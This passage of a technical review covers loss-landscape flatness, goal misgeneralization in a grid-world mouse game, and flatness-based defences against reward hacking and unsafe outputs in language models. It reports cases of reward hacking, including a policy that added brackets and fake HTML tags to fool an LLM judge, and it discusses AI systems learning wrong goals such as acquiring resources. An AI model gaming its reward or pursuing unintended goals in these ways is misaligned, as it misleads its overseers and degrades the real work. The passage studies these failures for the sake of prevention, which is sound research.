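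Hitchcock and Hoogland tested several sampling methods on networks of up to 100 million parameters, made only of linear layers, whose LLCs are known. All the methods could be right on average with a well-chosen step size, but the basic method often broke down numerically at those step sizes. A version that adapts the step for each weight, which Elliott and colleagues used, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions more accurately, but it tended to overestimate the LLC of less degenerate solutions. No theorem yet explains why any of these methods works on degenerate landscapes.

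Lau and colleagues recommend comparing LLC estimates only between models that share a context. In one such comparison, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for sharpness, because the training settings could have caused both changes.

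### A mouse that learns to seek the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested their theory on a simplified version of a game from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A mouse moves one cell at a time around an open 11 by 11 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In the main runs, this reward was reduced by 2% for every step after the first, and the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of the training levels. In the rest, it was equally likely to be in any cell. The reward was correct in every level. The mouse's policy was a convolutional network that could see the whole grid.

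The policy didn't improve smoothly. It stayed nearly the same for long periods, then changed quickly to a different one. The researchers trained 25 models from different random seeds, with settings chosen to make as many runs as possible go through two such changes, and 23 of the models passed through all three of these policies:

| Policy | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
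| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the top left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each change of policy, regret fell and the LLC estimate rose sharply, as the theory predicted. The corner-seeking policy had a much lower LLC than the cheese-seeking one, which supports the simplicity explanation. In the run the paper shows in detail, a developer who stopped training after 2,000 updates would have had a mouse that didn't reliably seek the cheese. A developer who chose the model with the lowest LLC would also have chosen the wrong goal.

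The two policies differed in regret as well as simplicity, though. Across all 14,520 possible placements of mouse and cheese, the regret gap is about 0.37 for this mix of levels, much larger than the illustrative gaps above, so developers could have spotted the corner-seeking mouse from its training score without measuring the LLC. Elliott and colleagues checked whether the LLC merely reflected regret and found that the two weren't linearly related (p = 0.0001), but they could still be related nonlinearly.

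The hard case is when the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both get a perfect training score, as they do if the cheese is always in the corner. To approximate it, the researchers estimated the LLC again using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The change between policies often still appeared as a spike in the estimate or a change in its slope. But the estimates varied much more than before, both within each phase of training and between models. This is some evidence that the landscape can contain information about a goal when the training score doesn't, but it isn't enough to identify the goal in a particular model.

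Behaviour doesn't determine the LLC either. In every run, the LLC drifted down during the cheese-seeking phase, although the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Rising confidence could be another cause, because the curvature falls as the probabilities of wrong moves get closer to zero, and this lowers the LLC estimate. The weights grew steadily throughout training, which is consistent with rising confidence, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

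### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, but the mouse learned by gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved the two favour the same solutions. Gradient descent might linger at the corner-seeking policy for another reason, such as a small gradient towards a better policy.

The timing gives the theory mixed support. With an LLC difference of 202.5 and a regret gap of 0.37, the critical sample size is about 4,600 episodes. The mouse still wasn't reliably seeking the cheese after 2,000 updates. If each update used more than two episodes, training had already passed the critical size by then, and the formula, taken literally, predicts a much earlier switch than the one that happened. Elliott and colleagues use the theory for qualitative predictions and don't claim that it gives the right number of episodes.

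They also measured when the mouse changed from moving up or left at random to seeking the corner. Raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99 delayed this change by about 1,000 updates. That fits the theory, because wasted moves then reduce the return less and the regret gap is smaller, but a simple explanation based on weak gradients would also predict the delay. The effect of the mix of levels is more puzzling. The researchers reasoned that placing the cheese at random more often should increase the incentive to abandon the first policy. In their fitted formula, however, raising the share of such levels from 40% to 70% delayed the change by about 200 updates.

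In *my criticism of singular learning theory*, Skalse argues that the LLC doesn't measure the kind of complexity that would let us infer how a network generalizes. A function that looks implausible, or that would take a long program to write, may still have a low LLC in some architecture. The mouse results partly address this objection, since the policy that looks simpler to a person did have the lower LLC. But they come from one small game, and someone would have to repeat the comparison for other goals and architectures to know how often the LLC agrees with human judgments of simplicity.

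### Are aligned values more complex?

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to alignment. They imagine that developers have written a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and that only the intended behaviour fits all of this perfectly. That behaviour may require many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that complies with the specifications on most training inputs could be much simpler. If the shortcut's loss is only slightly higher, the free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner would prefer the shortcut until it had seen enough data. A model could then learn the wrong values even though the developers specified the right ones correctly.

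Elliott and colleagues extend this to agents trained in many environments. Acquiring resources is useful for many tasks, so a policy that always does so might be simpler than a large set of strategies, each suited to a different environment. Training could favour that policy even if it had higher regret.

The argument is valid for a Bayesian learner, given its assumptions. Its conclusion depends largely on whether the intended values are more complex than the alternatives, and by how much. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give plausible reasons but no measurements. They also describe an experiment in which the simpler solution was the better one. Small transformers trained on regression problems first approached a solution that worked on new problems, then moved to one with a higher LLC that had memorized the training problems. Stopping early would have helped there, but it would have left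 the mouse seeking the corner. So a low LLC is a good sign only if the intended behaviour is the simple one, and we can't establish that without knowing what the simple solution does.

There is also little evidence on how often the problem occurs in current language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only one positive result for goal misgeneralization, a weak one from Betley and colleagues, and suggests that the behaviour may have been random or inconsistent. It also describes the concept as poorly defined. Reaching a corner of a grid is a clear goal, but it is often hard to say what goal a chatbot is pursuing, or whether it has one.

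### Changing the training levels

If the wrong goal loses too little reward during training, developers can change the training levels so that it loses more. In the mouse's grid, the corner-seeking policy loses an average of 0.62 in reward on levels with randomly placed cheese. If only 1% of levels are like this, the regret gap is 0.0062 and the critical sample size is about 420,000 episodes. At 60%, the critical sample size is about 4,600. The LLC difference is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the data. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to seek it wherever it was.

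Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed a method that finds useful levels automatically. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly in it and still do badly at the intended one. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average. A policy that ignores the intended goal only in the distinguishing levels lowers the average by at most 0.01, so training may well produce it. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each by pursuing the wrong goal, its average reward would be more than 0.45 below the best possible.

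Their alternative is to minimize the *maximum* expected regret. An adversary picks the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose levels where ignoring it loses reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the levels available to the adversary. The guarantee holds whichever goal is simpler, and the proof doesn't use the geometry of the loss landscape.

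Real adversaries are less thorough than this ideal one. One method the researchers tested keeps a collection of levels on which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced method also creates new levels by making small edits to these. In their version of the cheese game, which has maze walls, the mouse reliably sought the cheese under ordinary training only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. With exact regret calculations, the more advanced method worked in all three games they tried, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

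Exact calculations are rarely possible outside such games, and estimates can mislead the adversary. In one game, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and the unintended goal was to hoard keys. The researchers estimated the best possible reward in each level from the highest reward any attempt had earned so far. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance in the distinguishing levels, which had few chests, so its regret there looked small. The adversary therefore neglected those levels, and the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training.

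An adversary is also limited to levels it can find or create. When none of the original levels was distinguishing, the method worked only if its edits could produce distinguishing ones. For a reward model that scores confidence as if it were accuracy, the equivalent would be finding or writing confident but wrong answers. Someone would then have to label them correctly, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues caution that the reward may be wrong in such unusual cases.

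## Flat reward optima and reward hacking

The agents in CoinRun and the cheese games learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Language models often train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and proxies contain errors. Reward hacking happens when a model exploits those errors to score well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended reward. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point but also limits how much it can learn. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose seeking flat regions of the reward instead, arguing that hacks often lie at sharp peaks.

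In earlier arguments, flatness was a sign that a model's good fit would carry over to new data, but here it is supposed to be a sign that the proxy reward is accurate for the answers the model now gives.

### Three surfaces

Reinforcement learning climbs the policy's expected reward, which is a function of the policy's parameters $w$:

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward. Its best points are peaks, and a peak is flat if the expected reward falls slowly as $w$ changes. But $\tilde r$ is also a surface in its own right, as a function of the answer $y$. That surface is steep where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. Finally, a reward model has its own training loss, which is a function of the reward model's parameters. (Sharpness-aware versions of DPO also flatten a loss on human comparisons, but as a function of the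 policy's parameters.)

Flatness in one of these surfaces doesn't imply flatness in another. In the one-weight reward model that scored the gap between two answers as $wx$, raising $w$ from 1 to 5 made the training loss about 30 times flatter but made the reward five times steeper in $x$.

The policy's surface can also be flat for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is flat whenever the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly, but by tiny margins, therefore produces a flat surface and very slow learning. The lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this bound ten times longer. The same reward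 model can produce a flat surface for one language model and a steep one for another.

### Penalizing the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues would ideally subtract the reward model's error on the policy's current answers from the policy's reward. They measure this error with the Bradley-Terry loss. Computing it during training would require fresh human comparisons at every step, so they penalize the size of the gradient instead:

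$$\max_w \; J(w) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(w)\rVert^2$$

This is *gradient regularization*. In practice, the method computes the gradient $g_1$ of the loss $-J$, moves the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon g_1$ uphill in loss, and computes a second gradient $g_2$ there. It then returns to the starting point and updates the parameters with

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

If $\gamma=\varepsilon$, only $g_2$ remains, and the update matches SAM's except that the length of the uphill step varies with the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues set $\gamma=\varepsilon$ in their mathematics experiments, so those results are also evidence about SAM.

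The penalty is only indirectly linked to flatness, because the gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, sharp or flat. Near the top, the gradient is larger on sharper peaks. At a distance of 0.01, the squared gradient is 1 if the curvature is 100 and 0.0001 if the curvature is 1. The penalty therefore favours flat peaks only because training approaches peaks gradually and with noise.

Like plain sharpness, the penalty changes when the parameters are rescaled. For a policy built like the two-weight network, the squared gradient is about 50 times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

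### From parameters to actions

The next step, from *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025), connects the policy's parameters to its actions. In the paper, the policy picks an action, such as the forces on a robot's joints, by adding Gaussian noise to a mean action $\mu_w(s)$ for the situation $s$. A small parameter change $\epsilon$ shifts the mean by about $M\epsilon$, where the matrix $M$ holds the slopes of the mean action with respect to the parameters. The noise stays the same, so the change has about the same effect as adding $M\epsilon$ to every action in that situation. If the reward stays high after the parameter change, it also stays high after that shift in the actions.

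Lee and Yoon state the result as a limit on the radius $\Delta$ within which the policy tolerates changes to its actions. If the reward is flat within a distance $E$ in the parameters, then approximately

$$\Delta \le \lVert M\rVert E$$

The formula gives an upper limit on the radius, but the argument requires a lower limit. Suppose an action has two components, one that moves by 10 per unit of parameter change and another that moves by 0.1. With $E=0.1$, the formula allows a radius of up to 1, but flatness guarantees tolerance only for shifts of up to 0.01 in the second component. Ackermann and colleagues add the assumption that some parameter change can produce any small change in the action. That rules out a guaranteed radius of zero, but the radius still depends on the least sensitive component. A parameter change also shifts the actions in all situations together, so tolerating it doesn't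 guarantee that the policy tolerates unrelated shifts in each situation.

The experiments are more convincing than the formula. Lee and Yoon trained simulated robots to move, using either PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, or PPO with SAM. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions:

| Robot | Largest eigenvalue, PPO | Largest eigenvalue, with SAM | Reward without and with noise, PPO | Reward without and with noise, with SAM |
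|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 4,758 → 1,469 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 4,883 → 607 | 5,129 → 2,033 |

The flatter policies lost a smaller share of their reward in all three cases. In a simple navigation task, PPO took the shortest path, through a narrow gap between obstacles, whereas the policy trained with SAM kept a safer distance from them. The flatter policies also coped better when Lee and Yoon added random noise to the reward during training, although reward hacking exploits consistent errors rather than random ones.

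### From steep rewards to wrong rewards

Ackermann and colleagues then consider pairs of actions that are close together but get very different proxy rewards. Call a pair steep if the two actions are at most $\delta$ apart and their rewards differ by more than $K$. Suppose the policy tolerates shifts of up to $D$ in its actions with a loss of at most $\ell$ in expected reward. Suppose also that the proxy's slope changes by at most $b$ per unit of distance, and let $Z$ be the policy's noise. The slope of the proxy at the mean action is then at most

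$$G = \frac{\ell}{D} + \frac{b}{2}D + b\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert$$

A pair can be steep only if at least one of its actions is further than $(K/\delta - G)/b$ from the mean. Most actions are near the mean, so steep pairs are rare if this distance is large enough.

Flatness enters only through $\ell/D$, and this term can be small compared with the noise term. For example, if an action has 100 components with noise of 0.1 in each, and $b=1$, $D=0.1$ and $\ell=0.01$, then the noise has a typical length of 1 and $G$ is 1.15. The bound then guarantees that at most about 0.5% of pairs have a slope above 2.35. Making the reward ten times flatter, with $\ell=0.001$, lowers that threshold only to 2.26. The bound is also weakest for the most abrupt hacks. If a judge's score jumps when an answer gains a few brackets, $b$ is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

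The last step assumes that the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Any steep pair with $K > L\delta$ must then be an error in the proxy. If a share $P$ of the policy's pairs are steep, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

For example, if the proxy's rewards differ by 2 in a tenth of pairs, and the true rewards in those pairs differ by at most 0.1, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

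Together, these steps show that flatness limits steep pairs and that steep pairs imply errors, but a proxy without steep pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, reversing the sign of the true reward gives a proxy that is exactly as smooth but ranks every pair in the wrong order. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only errors from overly sharp peaks.

### Distances between answers

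The proof is for policies that choose actions by adding Gaussian noise to a mean, so it doesn't apply directly to language models, which choose tokens one at a time from a fixed list. It is also unclear when two answers count as close. "The answer is 41" and "The answer is 42" differ in one token, but one may be right and the other wrong, so the true reward is not smooth if distance is the number of changed tokens.

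Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead, perhaps using a language model's internal representations. The argument then covers errors like that of the reward model whose preferences reversed when answers were reworded. The suggestion works less well for mathematics, where they concede that one could reasonably define the true reward as zero for everything except a single correct answer in the right format.

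Consistent biases are even harder to avoid by favoring flat reward optima. A reward model that adds 0.3 points for each unit of confidence has the same gentle slope everywhere, so it has no sharp peak to avoid. The same is true when ratings rise steadily with flattery and the model predicts them accurately.

### Tests on summaries and instructions

The first experiments used *reference resets*, which replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy about every 200 steps. Ackermann and colleagues expected the long training between resets to flatten the solution without an explicit penalty for sharpness. The task was to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the true reward, both labelling the comparisons used to train the proxy and scoring the results.

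For each checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter policy, they perturbed the parameters in 32 ways and took the largest fall in expected reward as the measure of sharpness. After each reset, the gradient first spiked as the reward rose. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers all fell. That fits the theory, but all three could also have fallen because training was settling down. Also, 32 perturbations will almost always miss the steepest of a billion directions, so this measure is closer to average than to worst-case sharpness.

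A better test varied the strength of gradient regularization directly. Stronger regularization gave a lower reward-model loss, and at the strongest setting the loss fell below its initial value, which did not happen with the KL penalty or reference resets. The reward model's accuracy therefore changed with the pressure towards flatness, although the intervention may also have changed the policy in other ways.

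Reference resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for a larger one. The share rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for one of two Qwen models and fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for the other. In theory, the best policy after $k$ resets is the same as the best policy with no resets and a KL penalty $k$ times weaker. But weakening the penalty alone didn't produce the same gains, so the path training took seems to have mattered.

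Ackermann and colleagues then tested explicit gradient regularization on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. The table gives the share of answers that beat a reference answer, for Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes:

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
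| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They repeated the whole process three times for the middle size, including training new reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Reference resets did best with the most accurate reward model, where there was less to exploit.

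GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for this experiment and judged the final answers, so the results show that the policies exploited fewer of the reward model's mistakes about GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. If GPT-4.1 Nano prefers flattering or overconfident answers, a policy that learned to give them would have counted as a success.

### A judge that models can fool

The clearest case of hacking came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. In one version of the experiment, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters read the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response for correctness. The policy also earned points for formatting in both versions. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

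| Training | 0.5 billion, program | 1.5 billion, program | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger policy went from solving more than a third of the problems to solving almost none. In the smaller policy's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. That policy had learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags that caused the judge to misgrade its answers. Gradient regularization largely prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12.3 points for the larger policy and 16.8 for the smaller one.

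These gaps are large, and for the smaller policy they well exceed the variation between three random seeds. The size of the advantage over the KL penalty is less certain, because Ackermann and colleagues reused the penalty strengths from their earlier experiments without tuning them for this task. The hack also fits the theory unusually well, since odd formatting changes the judge's score without changing the answer's meaning.

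The results with the program are harder to call reward hacking. Up to three of the five available points were for formatting, and policies trained without regularization had slightly better formatting but lower accuracy than those trained with gradient regularization. Regularization helped the designers, but the policies trained without it were earning points that the designers had explicitly offered.

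The exact reason for the gains is uncertain. To save time, the method computes its second gradient on answers from the unperturbed policy. In the summarization task, this shortcut reached a win rate of 58.4% at its best setting, while sampling new answers from the perturbed policy, which is closer to the theory, reached 53.0%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the lower rate to extra noise from the new samples, but they ran each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. A more exact version of SAM's gradient also did worse, for reasons that are similarly unclear.

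### Sharp rewards in image generation

Images avoid one difficulty with text because the distance between two of them is easy to define, at least in pixels. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that learn to raise the score of a reward model. They measured how far the score $r$ could fall when an image $x$ changed slightly:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

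Sharpness here is a property of the reward as a function of the output, and doesn't involve the generator's parameters. During fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, two other scores of image quality. Images in sharper regions of the reward therefore tended to get worse scores from models that the generator hadn't trained on.

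Both scores come from models used as proxies for human preference, so they may share some of the reward model's biases. The measurements were also taken over the course of a single kind of training. If sharpness rises during training while quality falls, the two will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

Kim and Sim's training method lowers the reward by a small change to the image, a small change to the generator's parameters, or both, and then trains the generator to do well even so. The ablation allows a direct comparison between flatness in the two spaces:

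| ImageReward score after training with | DRaFT | AlignProp | ReFL | DRTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.126 | 0.032 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Perturbed images | 0.182 | 0.453 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| Perturbed parameters | 0.157 | 0.511 | 0.882 | 0.853 |
| Both | 0.191 | 0.528 | 0.932 | 0.903 |

The columns are four existing methods for fine-tuning a generator. Each perturbation improved this score, and neither was always better than the other. The PickScore results were less uniform, and each perturbation alone slightly lowered the DRTune result.

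Reduced hacking may not explain all of the gain on the other scores. With AlignProp, the method also raised the proxy reward that the generator was trained on from 25.1 to 32.0, so more effective training could account for some of the gain. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images. Their choices supported the method, but the researchers caution that the study was too small for firm conclusions.

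### Flatness and the variety of answers

*Flat-RLVR*, a preprint from October 2026, uses SAM in reinforcement learning for a different purpose, which is to address the loss of variety in a model's solutions. Its rewards come from programs that check answers to mathematics problems. Training tends to concentrate probability on a few successful solutions and suppress rarer correct ones. The paper calls this *distribution sharpening*, which refers to the spread of probability over answers, not the curvature of a loss.

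The researchers measured variety by counting the problems for which at least one of 256 attempts was correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding SAM to a standard method raised the share of problems solved this way, averaged over five tests, from 64.8% to 67.3%, while single-attempt accuracy went from 15.6% to 15.2%. The error margins of about three points overlap, but the 256-attempt average rose for all six combinations of two models and three training methods. The solution with SAM was also flatter, as random noise in the weights raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.44 without SAM.

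This is evidence that flatness-seeking training changes which answers a language model gives. The paper didn't test whether the policies exploited errors in the reward, so it isn't evidence about reward hacking. The variety is also a drawback when single attempts matter. On a programming test, SAM raised success within 256 attempts from 85.6% to 89.6% but lowered single-attempt success from 56.7% to 54.5%.

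### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could favour flat but incorrect peaks. It might then cause reward hacking, and monitoring the gradient during training could be misleading. They haven't seen this happen and don't know of proxies with such peaks. But the steady biases described above seem plausible candidates, and with a very simple policy, even an abrupt error can end in a flat region.

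Suppose a policy with one parameter $w$ chooses between an honest answer, which earns a proxy reward of 0, and a hack, which earns 1. It chooses the hack with probability $\sigma(w)$, so its expected reward is $\sigma(w)$ and the gradient of that reward is $\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))$. The gradient is 0.25 when the policy hacks half the time but only 0.0066 when it hacks 99.3% of the time, because the reward surface flattens as the policy finishes learning to hack.

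Gradient regularization delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. A penalty of 2.5 on the squared gradient weakens the push towards the hack by 40% when the policy hacks 12% of the time, but strengthens it by 40% when the policy hacks 88% of the time. The method would have the same effect on a correct answer with the same rewards.

Whether hacks are usually sharper than honest solutions is an empirical question. The online post *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* discusses a training method that adds random noise to a model's weights and moves towards the noisy copies that earn more reward, which in effect raises the average reward over a region of parameter space. When researchers rewarded a model only for being brief, this method produced far fewer of the uselessly short answers that reinforcement learning tends to produce. One commenter on the post doubted that the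 result would generalize, because reward hacking doesn't seem to be a more brittle strategy in general. What counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted, and there is no obvious reason it should match a simple geometric property.

The height of a peak matters as well as its sharpness. With one parameter and noise of 0.1, a hack with a peak reward of 1.0 and a curvature of 100 has an average reward of 0.5, which is lower than the average for an honest solution with a peak reward of 0.8 and a curvature of 1. If the hack's curvature is only 10, its average is 0.95, which is higher than the honest solution's even though the hack is still ten times sharper.

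The gradient is more useful as a warning sign when it rises than when it stays low. In the GSM8K runs with a judge, it rose as hacking began, and a developer who saw this could have stopped training to inspect the answers. A rise can also be harmless, as it was after each reference reset, when the policy was learning quickly. A low gradient could mean that the proxy is accurate, that it barely separates the likely answers, or that the policy has settled on a hack. To find out which, developers need to check some of the policy's current answers against a judgment that doesn't come from the proxy.

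## Preference training that seeks flat minima

Developers can also look for flat minima with DPO, which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If its loss is flat, small changes to the parameters leave most of the trained preferences intact. Two methods from 2026 apply SAM to DPO-style losses, and both perturb only a small share of the model's parameters.

### Finding the safety-related parameters

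Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, start from the idea that safety behaviour depends on relatively few neurons. They argue that flattening the loss in every direction would constrain parameters that a model needs for handling new kinds of prompt. Their method, ShaPO, works in four steps:

1. Freeze the language model and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones by the activations in the final layer. The probe's weights define a direction $p$.
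2. Score each neuron by $|\langle v_j, p\rangle|$, where $v_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the model's activations when it fires.
3. Select the 1% of neurons with the highest scores.
4. Run preference training, but on every fifth step take SAM's uphill step in the selected parameters only. Then update the whole model with the gradient from that point.

Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen by this score, produced over 80% of the worst-case rise in the preference loss. Perturbing random sets of the same size produced much less. The score therefore finds parameters to which the loss is unusually sensitive.

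It is less clear that these parameters control safety. Yang and colleagues found that the tokens most similar to the probe's direction were mostly swear words and insults in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but mostly fragments with no obvious link to harm in the 8-billion-parameter version. Recognizing harm may also be separate from refusing to help with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *LLM-VA* that a model's judgment of whether a prompt is safe and its decision to answer lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a probe for harmful content could miss some of the neurons that matter for refusal.

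### Random, uniform and selective flattening

The most informative experiment trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO four times, changing only which parameters SAM perturbed. The training data was PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of answer pairs with safety labels. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on four other safety benchmarks:

- Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a model should refuse.
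- HarmBench contains adversarial prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.
- HH-RLHF-Safety comes from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.
- SaladBench includes harmful requests in indirect or multi-step forms.

The table gives attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. Two models, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, judged whether the answers were unsafe.

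| Parameters flattened | Same dataset, MD-Judge | Same dataset, NVIDIA | Four other benchmarks, MD-Judge | Four other benchmarks, NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 26.57% | 14.41% | 28.78% | 16.91% |
| Random | 26.89% | 14.34% | 28.56% | 16.87% |
| All (uniform) | 25.56% | 13.03% | 26.83% | 15.12% |
| Safety-related (selective) | 27.32% | 13.91% | 26.31% | 14.12% |

Random flattening made almost no difference, so it matters which parameters SAM perturbs. Selective flattening lowered the rate on the four other benchmarks by 2.5 points according to MD-Judge and 2.8 according to NVIDIA's judge. On the original dataset, it lowered the rate according to one judge but not the other. Since the objective and the data stayed the same, the drop on the other benchmarks is fairly direct evidence that flattening can improve safety behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

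However, most of the benefit didn't depend on the probe. Uniform flattening produced 1.95 of the 2.47 points of improvement by one judge and 1.79 of the 2.79 by the other. It also helped more on the new benchmarks than on the original dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that it damages robustness under distribution shift. The paper's discussion describes random flattening as slightly better than uniform, but its figures show the opposite.

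Selective flattening outperforms uniform flattening by 0.5 points when scored by one judge and by 1.0 when scored by the other. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a different random seed might reverse the order. The two judges' scores for the same answers differ by about 12 points, far more than any effect of flattening. The averages also seem to give larger benchmarks more weight, since a plain mean of DPO's four MD-Judge rates would be 27.4% instead of 28.78%.

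### Where the larger gains come from

The effects in the paper's main results look much larger. These results cover a token-level version of ShaPO, which trains on the labelled comparisons, and a reward-level version, which also uses a reward model. The table gives attack success rates on the four other benchmarks, averaged over both judges. Dr.DPO is an earlier variant of DPO that guards against unreliable comparisons.

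| Model | DPO | Dr.DPO | ShaPO, token level | ShaPO, reward level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.21% | 23.90% | 7.71% | 6.91% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.58% | 1.20% | 0.59% | 0.99% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 22.85% | 2.09% | 1.37% | 0.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.39% | 1.05% | 0.42% | 0.55% |

Flattening can't explain the whole gap between DPO and ShaPO. In the controlled comparison, DPO with selective flattening averaged 20.2% over the two judges, but the token-level version of ShaPO in this table reached 1.37% with the same language model. This version presumably builds on a stronger objective than plain DPO. If that objective was Dr.DPO, flattening contributed 0.7 points of the 21.5-point gap for LLaMA-3-8B, though it would still have made a large difference for Pythia.

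Yang and colleagues ran a better test by adding ShaPO to each of five objectives, DPO and four of its variants, on the two smaller models. They measured how often the model's answer beat the dataset's preferred one. This win rate rose in all ten cases, by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The reward-level version has another source of improvement. It replaces the label on each comparison with a target probability from a separate reward model $R$:

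$$t = \sigma\big(10\,[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)]\big)$$

It then trains the language model's own preference probability, $p$, towards $t$. Another ablation separates the effect of this change from that of flattening. On the same four benchmarks, adding reward supervision to DPO cut the MD-Judge rate from 28.78% to 17.33%, and flattening then lowered it to 15.98%. Reward supervision therefore accounted for 11.5 points of the 12.8-point reduction. The reward model had learned from PKU-SafeRLHF data, so it passed on additional information from human safety labels.

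Yang and colleagues also flipped up to 40% of the training labels. The reward-level version had the highest win rate at every level of noise, but this follows from its loss:

$$-\big[t\log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Swapping the two answers changes $t$ to $1-t$ and $p$ to $1-p$, which leaves the loss unchanged, so flipped labels can't affect it, with or without flattening. They can affect the token-level version, which still did better than the earlier methods, so its results are more relevant to flatness.

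### Models that refuse too much

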